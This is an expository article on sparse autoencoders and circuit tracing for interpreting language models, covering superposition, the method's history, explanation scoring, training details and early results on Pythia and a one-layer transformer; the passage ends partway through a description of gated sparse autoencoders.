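# Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in language models: origins, scaling and use

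## What sparse autoencoders are for, and who proposed them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers that the language model has computed partway through its work and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each item is called a feature, and researchers hope that a person can say what it stands for, such as Arabic script or references to court cases. Circuit tracing uses these dictionaries to graph, for one prompt at a time, which features fed into which others as the model produced its answer. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by breaking its computation into parts. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, because a model's answers alone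 may not show whether it relied on a biased shortcut or was deceptive.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives each one a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. A token's vector, as the layers update it, is called its residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers.

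Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads, each of which computes how much weight the current token should give to each token so far, then copies over a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds to the stream. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers that the function outputs are the neurons. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total. An activation is the vector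 of numbers at any one point in the network for one token, such as the residual stream after some layer or the values of one MLP's neurons.

A circuit is a group of components, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out one identifiable task in the model. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a well-known circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Alice handed a snack to" with "Bob". They found attention heads that detect which name has occurred twice, others that steer attention away from that name, and others that copy the remaining name. This kind of account requires each part to have a role that one can describe. In the MLPs, the obvious part to describe is the neuron, but neurons often turn out to be a poor choice.

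### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as those in vision models that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. A neuron with several meanings is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), also from Anthropic, describes a typical example, a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When such a neuron fires, an observer learns very little about which of its meanings applies.

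The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It starts from the idea that a network represents each property of its input, each underlying feature, as a direction in activation space. If the underlying features have strengths $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the activation is

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n.$$

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more underlying features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, so when one underlying feature is active, several others look slightly active too. If each underlying feature is active only rarely, overlapping ones are rarely active together, and the benefit of storing more of them may outweigh the interference.

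The smallest case has two underlying features and one dimension. If the features have opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, a ReLU can read the first from $h$ and the second from $-h$. When $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, $h = 0.8$ and both readings are right. When $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, $h = 0.3$ and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one token in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state that as the two features become sparser, the share of their variance that a ReLU readout misses approaches zero, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half.

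Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone building it in. They generated artificial data from features they had chosen, and trained a small network to compress the $n$ feature values into $m$ dimensions and then recover them, using $h = Wx$ and $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. The training penalty was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, it began to store the others as well. Networks with twenty features and five dimensions behaved similarly, first pairing features in opposite directions, as in the example above, and then using more complex geometric arrangements. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it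 had dimensions.

This shows that superposition can happen, and roughly when, but not that it is common in language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because when underlying features are directions spread across many neurons, each neuron takes part in many features. But polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. Shi and colleagues point out that underlying features at right angles to one another still produce polysemantic neurons if the whole set of directions is rotated away from the neuron axes.

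Bricken and colleagues found another way polysemantic neurons can arise when they tried to train a model without superposition. They forced activations to be so sparse that, at the extreme, only one neuron fired at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small example suggests why. One neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing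 the architecture would not give them a fully monosemantic language model, in which each neuron has a single meaning, and that it was better to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training.

Such a decomposition needs an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more directions than the activation has dimensions. Standard tools like principal component analysis cannot supply one, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. With an overcomplete dictionary, infinitely many different sums can produce the same activation, so one looks for a sparse sum, which has only a few terms. Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of finding both the directions and the few strengths that fit each activation. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest exact sum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and all practical methods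 approximate.

### From sparse coding to language models

Different parts of the method came from different papers. The mathematics came from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm required to describe patches of photographs with few active elements learned small edge-like patterns, much like the ones that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In a 1997 paper, they asked whether the primary visual cortex uses an overcomplete code of this kind.

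Gabriel Goh, in the blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016), applied the idea to the activations of artificial networks. Researchers already knew that some directions in these activations had a meaning. For example, adding a "smile vector" to the code for a face made the face smile. Goh conjectured that the whole activation was a sparse sum of such directions, which he called atoms, and that there could be far more atoms than dimensions. He used k-SVD, an existing dictionary-learning algorithm, to recover atoms from a network that compresses and redraws faces and from one that writes captions for images. The face atoms corresponded to lighting, sunglasses, facial hair and the angle of the head. In the captioning network, he examined a photograph of toy figures on a keyboard whose caption didn't mention the figures. His decomposition contained an atom for skateboarders as well as one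 for the keyboard, so the network had encoded some kind of figure, but its language part had left it out of the caption. Goh ended with a question that also arises in later work on SAEs, whether sparse coding is the true structure of the data or only an approximation to it.

*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied Goh's approach to text, turning 500-dimensional sentence vectors into sparse codes of 2,000 dimensions. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer language model, using one dictionary for the residual stream at all layers. According to the blog post *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, they collected vectors from many batches of sentences, then used an iterative algorithm, FISTA, to reduce the gap between each vector and its sparse reconstruction. Sparse,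 overcomplete dictionaries for transformers therefore existed before anyone proposed sparse autoencoders for this purpose.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published on 14 September 2022, gave researchers a new reason to look for overcomplete dictionaries and listed dictionary learning among the possible remedies for superposition. It claimed to have demonstrated superposition, not to have originated the idea. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, responded with the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They proposed replacing elaborate dictionary learning algorithms with a network that had one hidden layer and a penalty on the total strength of its active features. On artificial data, the network recovered the directions that had generated the data, which somewhat surprised them. The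 results on a small language model looked different enough from those on artificial data that they called for more experiments, and they published early so that others could build on the work. Researchers at Anthropic were already pursuing something similar, as one of them wrote in reply to the report.

The first demonstrations on language models came within three weeks of each other. On 15 September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, working mainly on Pythia-70M. Three of the five authors listed EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open language models, as an affiliation. A fourth, Sharkey, was by then at Apollo Research. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that their work built on the Conjecture report. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, on a one-layer transformer, followed on 4 October.

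In Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues credit "interim reports which independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach" after *Toy Models*, and name the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as the culmination of those reports. They also describe their autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's. They give two reasons for preferring it to classical dictionary learning, which help explain why this version caught on when Yun's had not. The first is that an autoencoder scales easily to billions of activations. The second is that an iterative solver may be so powerful that it extracts information from an activation that the model itself cannot use, since the model has only a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity at each step.

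In 2023, OpenAI published an influential interpretability paper on explaining single neurons automatically. Its paper on sparse autoencoders, by Leo Gao and colleagues, followed in June 2024 and dealt largely with scaling them up.

### OpenAI's score for explanations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published on 9 May, had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then graded each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Both SAE papers of that autumn used the grade as a yardstick, so its workings matter. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the class notes *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

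1. Run GPT-2 XL over 50,000 pieces of text, record the neuron's value on each token, and keep the 20 pieces on which it fires most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the values attached, and ask it for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some text without the values, and ask it to predict the neuron's value on each token. In this role GPT-4 is the simulator.
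4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true values. That number is the score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means that the explanation is useless for prediction. Cunningham and colleagues scored explanations of SAE features in the same way. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object", which could describe most English sentences, scored −0.11.

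The score depends heavily on the text used in step 3. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain almost no text that activates the neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes texts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. This score is higher, partly because it is easier to tell strong activations from ordinary text than to predict the neuron's full range of values.

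Correlation was also a substitute for a more demanding test, in which the researchers overwrote the neuron's true values with the simulated ones and checked how much the model's predictions changed. If $m(x)$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $m(x, s)$ for the same with simulated values and $m(x, \mu)$ for the same with the neuron stuck at its average value, this ablation score is

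$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[D(m(x,s),\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[D(m(x,\mu),\, m(x))]},$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the tokens. An explanation earns 1 if the model behaves as though nothing had changed, and 0 if it does no better than the average value. The test was expensive to run. Since the correlation tracked it reasonably well, Bills and colleagues relied mostly on the correlation.

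OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored badly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. Low scores are roughly what one would expect if most neurons are polysemantic, but a weak explainer or simulator would also produce them.

One experiment in the paper came close to the idea behind SAEs. Leo Gao, who later led the 2024 paper, tried explaining arbitrary directions instead of neurons. He started from a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its values, adjusted the direction so that its true values correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons there. The comparison favours the directions because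 the procedure optimised them for the same score used to evaluate them. The procedure also found directions one at a time and did not require them to add up to the model's activations, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder must.

Cunningham and colleagues used a cheaper version of the scheme. GPT-4 wrote each explanation after seeing five fragments of 64 tokens each. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature, because OpenAI's public interface did not return the GPT-4 token probabilities needed for scoring. The simulation used five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, so each feature's explanation and score were based on a few hundred tokens. Scores dropped considerably when only random fragments were used, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers.

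The score is known to be biased towards overly broad explanations. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "fires on the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it catches every true case, and the score penalises its false positives only lightly. Bills's team had also noticed overly broad explanations. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained, treating each explanation as a yes-or-no prediction of when the neuron fires. The explanations' precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted firings did not occur. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found little evidence of the causal role that the explanations implied.

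That last result concerns what the model does after a neuron or feature fires, which the score doesn't measure. The score only grades a description of the text that makes it fire. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. The explanation and the score would be the same in either case.

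## How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, with most strengths at zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should be close to the original activation. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and a penalty on using its features, and the autoencoder learns the features by training on a large number of activations.

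### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ features, Bricken and colleagues compute the strengths $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each row of $W_e$ is a detector for one feature. Its dot product with the activation is large when the activation points the same way as the row. The encoder bias $b_e$ shifts this dot product up or down before the ReLU. In the autoencoders that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the bias was always negative, so it worked as a threshold that the dot product had to exceed before the feature turned on. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. The encoder subtracts the vector $b_d$ and the decoder adds it back. $b_d$ starts out as the geometric median of the data, a kind of average,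 so the features describe how an activation differs from a typical one.

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The squared error measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The L1 penalty is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researchers set. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could double the length of every column and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

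To get training data, researchers run the language model over ordinary text and save the activations at one point in the network. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that each batch mixed many kinds of text. They trained the autoencoder for a million steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 8 billion in total, without using any activation twice. The language model itself does not change throughout this process.

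The two teams of 2023 disagreed about whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix for both, an arrangement known as tied weights, which halves the memory needed and gives each feature one unambiguous direction. Bricken and colleagues kept two matrices because they found that detectors learned something useful when free to differ from the directions. For example, three of their features respond to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The features' directions are close together, but their detectors tilt away from one another, which makes the three easier to tell apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper that the median cosine similarity between a feature's detector and its direction was only 0.5. Cosine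 similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### What the penalty does

Without the L1 penalty, a large dictionary can reproduce activations perfectly without making them any easier to interpret. Suppose each activation has 512 numbers and the dictionary has 1,024 features, one for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, this dictionary reproduces every activation exactly. But its features are just the original coordinates split by sign, and about half of them are active at any time.

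The L1 penalty discourages descriptions with many active features. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(1, 1)$ can be described by the two axes with strengths of 1 and 1, which total 2, or by the diagonal alone with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the description with one feature. A penalty on the squares of the strengths would instead encourage using more features. It would be 2 for either the axes or the diagonal, but only 1 for a mixture of all three with strengths 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. Counting the active features would be the most direct penalty, but a count changes in jumps, and training needs a slope to follow.

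If two underlying features often occur together, a sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by learning one feature for the pair instead of one for each. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* studies this failure on artificial data, where one can check the learned features against the true ones.

When $\lambda$ is too high, the SAE weakens features or loses them. Suppose a single feature has true strength $a$ and the SAE gives it strength $c$. The loss is $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = a - \lambda/2$, or at $c = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, $c$ is 1.5. Weak features therefore vanish, and the rest come out somewhat too weak, a defect called shrinkage that later sparsity rules are designed to remove. If $\lambda$ is high enough, every strength is zero and the SAE returns the same vector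 $b_d$ for every input. If $\lambda$ is too low, the reconstruction is accurate, but so many features are active that their sum is no easier to interpret than the original activation.

Researchers track this trade-off with L0, the average number of features active on a token. Cunningham and colleagues tested a range of penalties and found a smooth curve, with no sudden worsening in reconstruction that would indicate the right L0. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one. Choosing the dictionary that reconstructs best at a given L0 is also risky. In the artificial-data experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), when L0 was too low, an SAE with the correct features reconstructed the data worse than one whose features were mixtures of correlated ones, so choosing between them by reconstruction would mean rejecting the correct SAE.

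A dead feature is one that never activates on the data. When the ReLU returns zero for every activation, a small change to the feature's weights doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and the feature usually stays dead. It takes up a place in the dictionary but contributes nothing. Both 2023 studies found dead features, and in some layers they were so common that they defeated the purpose of a large dictionary.

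### An example in two dimensions

The smallest interesting dictionary has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Any two of these three vectors have a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose the encoder uses the same vectors as its detectors (tied weights) and there are no biases.

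| Activation | Dot products | Strengths after ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1 = (2, 0)$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | $(2, 0)$, exact |
| $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $(0.25, 0.43)$, half size |
| $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = (0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | $(0, 0)$, all three lost |

When only $d_1$ is present, it produces false readings of −1 on the other two detectors, which the ReLU removes. When $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both present, each halves the other's reading, so the encoder still picks the right two features but at half their correct strengths. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and leave the same activation as if none were present, so no method could recover them.

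When two features are active, an iterative solver would still find the strengths 1, 1 and 0, which reproduce the activation exactly. A single ReLU per feature can't do this in general. The detector for $d_1$ would have to tilt until it was at right angles to $d_2$ to read $d_1$ correctly when $d_2$ is present, but it would have to tilt the other way when $d_3$ is present. The encoder is therefore faster than an iterative solver but less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is small only if few features are active at once.

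More dimensions make this much easier. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/16, positive or negative. Each additional active feature therefore disturbs a reading only slightly, and a small negative bias keeps most false readings below zero. But if hundreds of features were active at once, the disturbances would add up.

### Recovering known features from artificial data

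Nobody has a list of a language model's underlying features, so the most direct way to test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is on data built from known features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported such a test in Conjecture's 2022 interim report. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each data point by adding together an average of five, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some directions appeared much more often than others. The researchers then trained SAEs on the sums alone.

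To compare the learned directions $D_j$ with the $G$ true ones $F_g$, they used the mean max cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(F_g, D_j).$$

The score measures how close each true direction is to its nearest learned direction, averaged over all the true directions. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true direction. The order of the learned features doesn't affect the score, and neither do features that match no true direction or duplicate another feature.

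The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3, and less well outside that range. Too large a dictionary did little harm, as the score fell only slowly with up to eight times as many learned features as true ones. Reconstruction error was a poor measure of recovery, because when the penalty was too low, the error was small but the learned directions were wrong.

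This matters for language models, where one can measure the reconstruction error but not the MMCS. The Conjecture team looked for other signs of a good setting and found three that worked on the artificial data. Dead features were rare until the dictionary had more features than the data contained. Both parts of the loss changed little when the penalty was near the right value. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with each other, which the team took as a good sign because there are many incorrect dictionaries and only one correct one.

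None of these signs was clear on a real model. The team trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and applied SAEs to the MLP activations in its second layer. Even a dictionary of 102,400 features had no dead ones. Dictionaries of different sizes had similarities of at most about 0.4, so they had mostly learned different features. These results might mean that the model had an enormous number of underlying features, or that the SAEs had not finished training. The report also listed other possible explanations, such as noise in real activations, or features that are better described by a spread of directions than by a single one.

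Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected there had been too little training. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary, which weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew and made good settings harder to find. He regretted mentioning a figure of more than 100,000 features as well, because many readers took it too seriously even though he had hedged it as "very weak, tentative evidence".

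In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in *Minor sparse coding update*, using a much smaller language model, whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions, and artificial data with eight times as many features as dimensions. The two sets of plots now looked much more alike. The researchers also listed what a random sample of 31 learned features responded to. Some were clear, such as Greek letters, decimal points in inequalities, and the full stop after "Mr" or "Dr". They labelled six "polysemantic", four of them with a question mark, but another feature, without that label, fired on both "rational" and words related to terrorism. The results were encouraging for such a small effort, but the descriptions were the researchers' own impressions, and they didn't compare the features with neurons.

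The features in the artificial data were also uncorrelated, although the report describes them as correlated. Its procedure gave each feature a fixed probability of appearing and switched the features on independently. An L1 penalty tends to merge features that occur together, so the experiment left out the hardest case. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) criticises toy experiments in general for typically using fewer than ten features with unrealistic properties. The Conjecture experiment used 512 features, so the criticism about number doesn't apply to it, but the one about unrealistic properties largely does.

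### Scores and patching on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to existing open models, mainly to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. To compare the features with those from simpler methods, they scored 150 features from each method with OpenAI's automated explanation score. In the residual stream, the simpler methods used the coordinates themselves, random directions, or directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis (ICA). PCA picks the directions along which activations vary most, while ICA picks those whose values are least like a bell curve.

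In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M (the fifth of six, counting from zero), ICA scored about as high, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. ICA was the strongest competitor throughout, and the paper gives a plausible explanation. Interference from many overlapping features has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a direction with a different distribution is more likely to be a real feature.

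Rarely active features may be easier to describe, which could bias the comparison in favor of SAEs. A PCA direction is active on roughly half of all tokens, whereas the threshold in an SAE keeps each feature off most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by letting only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions be active on each token, the same number as in the SAE. Doing so closed only a small part of the gap.

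Why the advantage fades in late layers is less clear. SAEs may work less well there, or the explanations may miss what the features do. Features near the end of a model are often easiest to describe by the tokens they make more likely, but the model that wrote the explanations was given only the text that activated them. One last-layer feature supports the second possibility. It is active inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis.

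The MLP layers gave mixed results. Many features scored higher than the neurons did, but in dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score. That left fewer active features than neurons, so the dictionary was no longer overcomplete. The paper suggests that MLP activations leave much of their space empty, because their nonlinearity rules out most negative values, and that features easily get stuck in the empty part. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features active.

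Cunningham and colleagues also ran an intervention, to see whether the model used the features. They took the sentences that Wang and colleagues had used, in which Alice hands a snack to Bob, and wrote variants with another name in Bob's place, such as Vanessa. They ran Pythia-410M on the Vanessa sentence and recorded the strength $\bar{c}_j$ of each feature in layer 11. They then ran the model on the Bob sentence and edited the residual stream at each token:

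$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, d_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the Bob sentence, $d_j$ is its direction, and $F$ is the set of patched features. If those features represent the name, the model should predict what it would have predicted for Vanessa. An automated search ranked the features by importance, and the researchers measured how close the predictions came to the Vanessa ones as they patched more of them.

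Patching SAE features brought the predictions as close to the target as patching PCA directions did, but with fewer patches and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. Even with every feature patched, the sparser dictionaries left the predictions some way short of the target, because the edit replaces only what the features capture and the reconstruction error from the Bob sentence stays in the residual stream. The test covers one simple behaviour and compares SAEs mainly with PCA.

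The SAE's features may have been easy to interpret, but its reconstruction left out a good deal of the information the model was using. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 25 is on average as unsure as if it had to pick among 25 equally likely tokens.

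### A one-layer model in detail

Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model in more detail. They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. In such a model, only the step that produces the output comes after the MLP, so researchers can see almost directly which tokens a feature makes more likely. The dictionaries they trained on the MLP activations had between 512 and 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. Most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096 features.

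"Towards Monosemanticity" first examines features whose meaning a short program can check. One of them responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That second share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at high values. The feature misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different Arabic feature is active.

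No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic, as this feature does. The team searched the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic for only one neuron, in just one of its texts. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread across many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1, so someone studying the neurons one by one would have missed it.

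The feature also affects the output in the way its description suggests. Setting it to zero made Arabic tokens less likely in Arabic text. The team also fixed features at high values while the model was generating text, and the text matched the features' interpretations. These results are some evidence for the interpretations because the SAE was trained only on activations, and its loss doesn't depend on what the model does with them afterwards.

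Other features responded to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64. A simple test for DNA had a correlation of 0.8 with the DNA feature. In nearly all the disagreements that the team examined, the text was DNA with a space or punctuation mark that the test did not allow for. The correlation for base64 was only 0.38, partly because the test also caught hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature. The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 and the dictionary of 4,096 had three, an example of what the team called feature splitting.

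Bricken and colleagues said they had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse. To judge a typical feature, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that looks clear at its strongest activations may be hard to interpret at weaker ones. The rating, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation with how specific it was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens promoted. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, with 412 ratings of 162 features and neurons, and the result depends on one person's judgement, but the difference is too large to put down to chance or a generous rater.

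Features were rated as fitting their interpretations less well when they were only weakly active. The paper suggests that a learned direction may sit at a slight angle to the one it should match, and so respond weakly to things it shouldn't. The analysis also left out some of the 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways.

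An SAE might find patterns that belong to the text rather than to the model. In one test of this, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and looked for matching features. The Arabic feature had a close counterpart, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features are therefore reproducible, but the two models could share patterns simply because they learned from the same text.

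As a control, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activations a structure that the text alone does not. This control now looks less reliable as a general test, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar scores on the usual SAE quality metrics for random and trained models. However, Bricken and colleagues had relied on reading the features, and the metrics may not be a substitute for that.

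They then asked how much of the MLP's work the dictionary accounts for. Let $L$ be the model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ its loss when the reconstruction replaces the MLP activations, and $L_0$ its loss when zeros replace them. The share of the loss recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

For the dictionary of 4,096 features, this was 79%. For the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, it was 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading these figures as the share of the MLP that they understood, because not every feature has a clear meaning and they expected each further gain to need more features than the last. They kept finding more features, and rarer ones, in larger dictionaries, which suggested that they had still not found all the features in a layer of 512 neurons.

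## Changes to the sparsity rule, and the defects they address

The L1 penalty made sparse autoencoders practical to train, but it distorts what they learn. It makes feature strengths too low, a problem researchers largely fixed in 2024 by changing the rule that decides which features are active. Other distortions affect which features the dictionary contains. These have been harder to remove because they come from the demand for sparsity itself.

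### Shrinkage and gated SAEs

Shrinkage lowers the strength of a lone active feature by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true strength of 2 becomes 1.9, because the loss $(2 - c)^2 + 0.2c$ is 0.39 at $c = 1.9$ and 0.40 at $c = 2$. Training therefore produces the wrong strength without reducing the number of active features. A feature with a true strength of 0.2 also loses 0.1, which is half its strength.

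Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a way to correct the shrinkage by scaling the strengths back up after training. They froze the detectors and directions of a trained SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the improvement that their gated design did. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the detectors and directions worse, which rescaling cannot fix.

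Their design, the gated SAE, separates two jobs of the encoder: deciding which features are active, and estimating how strong they are. Only the decision needs a sparsity penalty. The gated encoder computes

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_g(x - b_d) + b_g > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x - b_d) + b_m\big),$$

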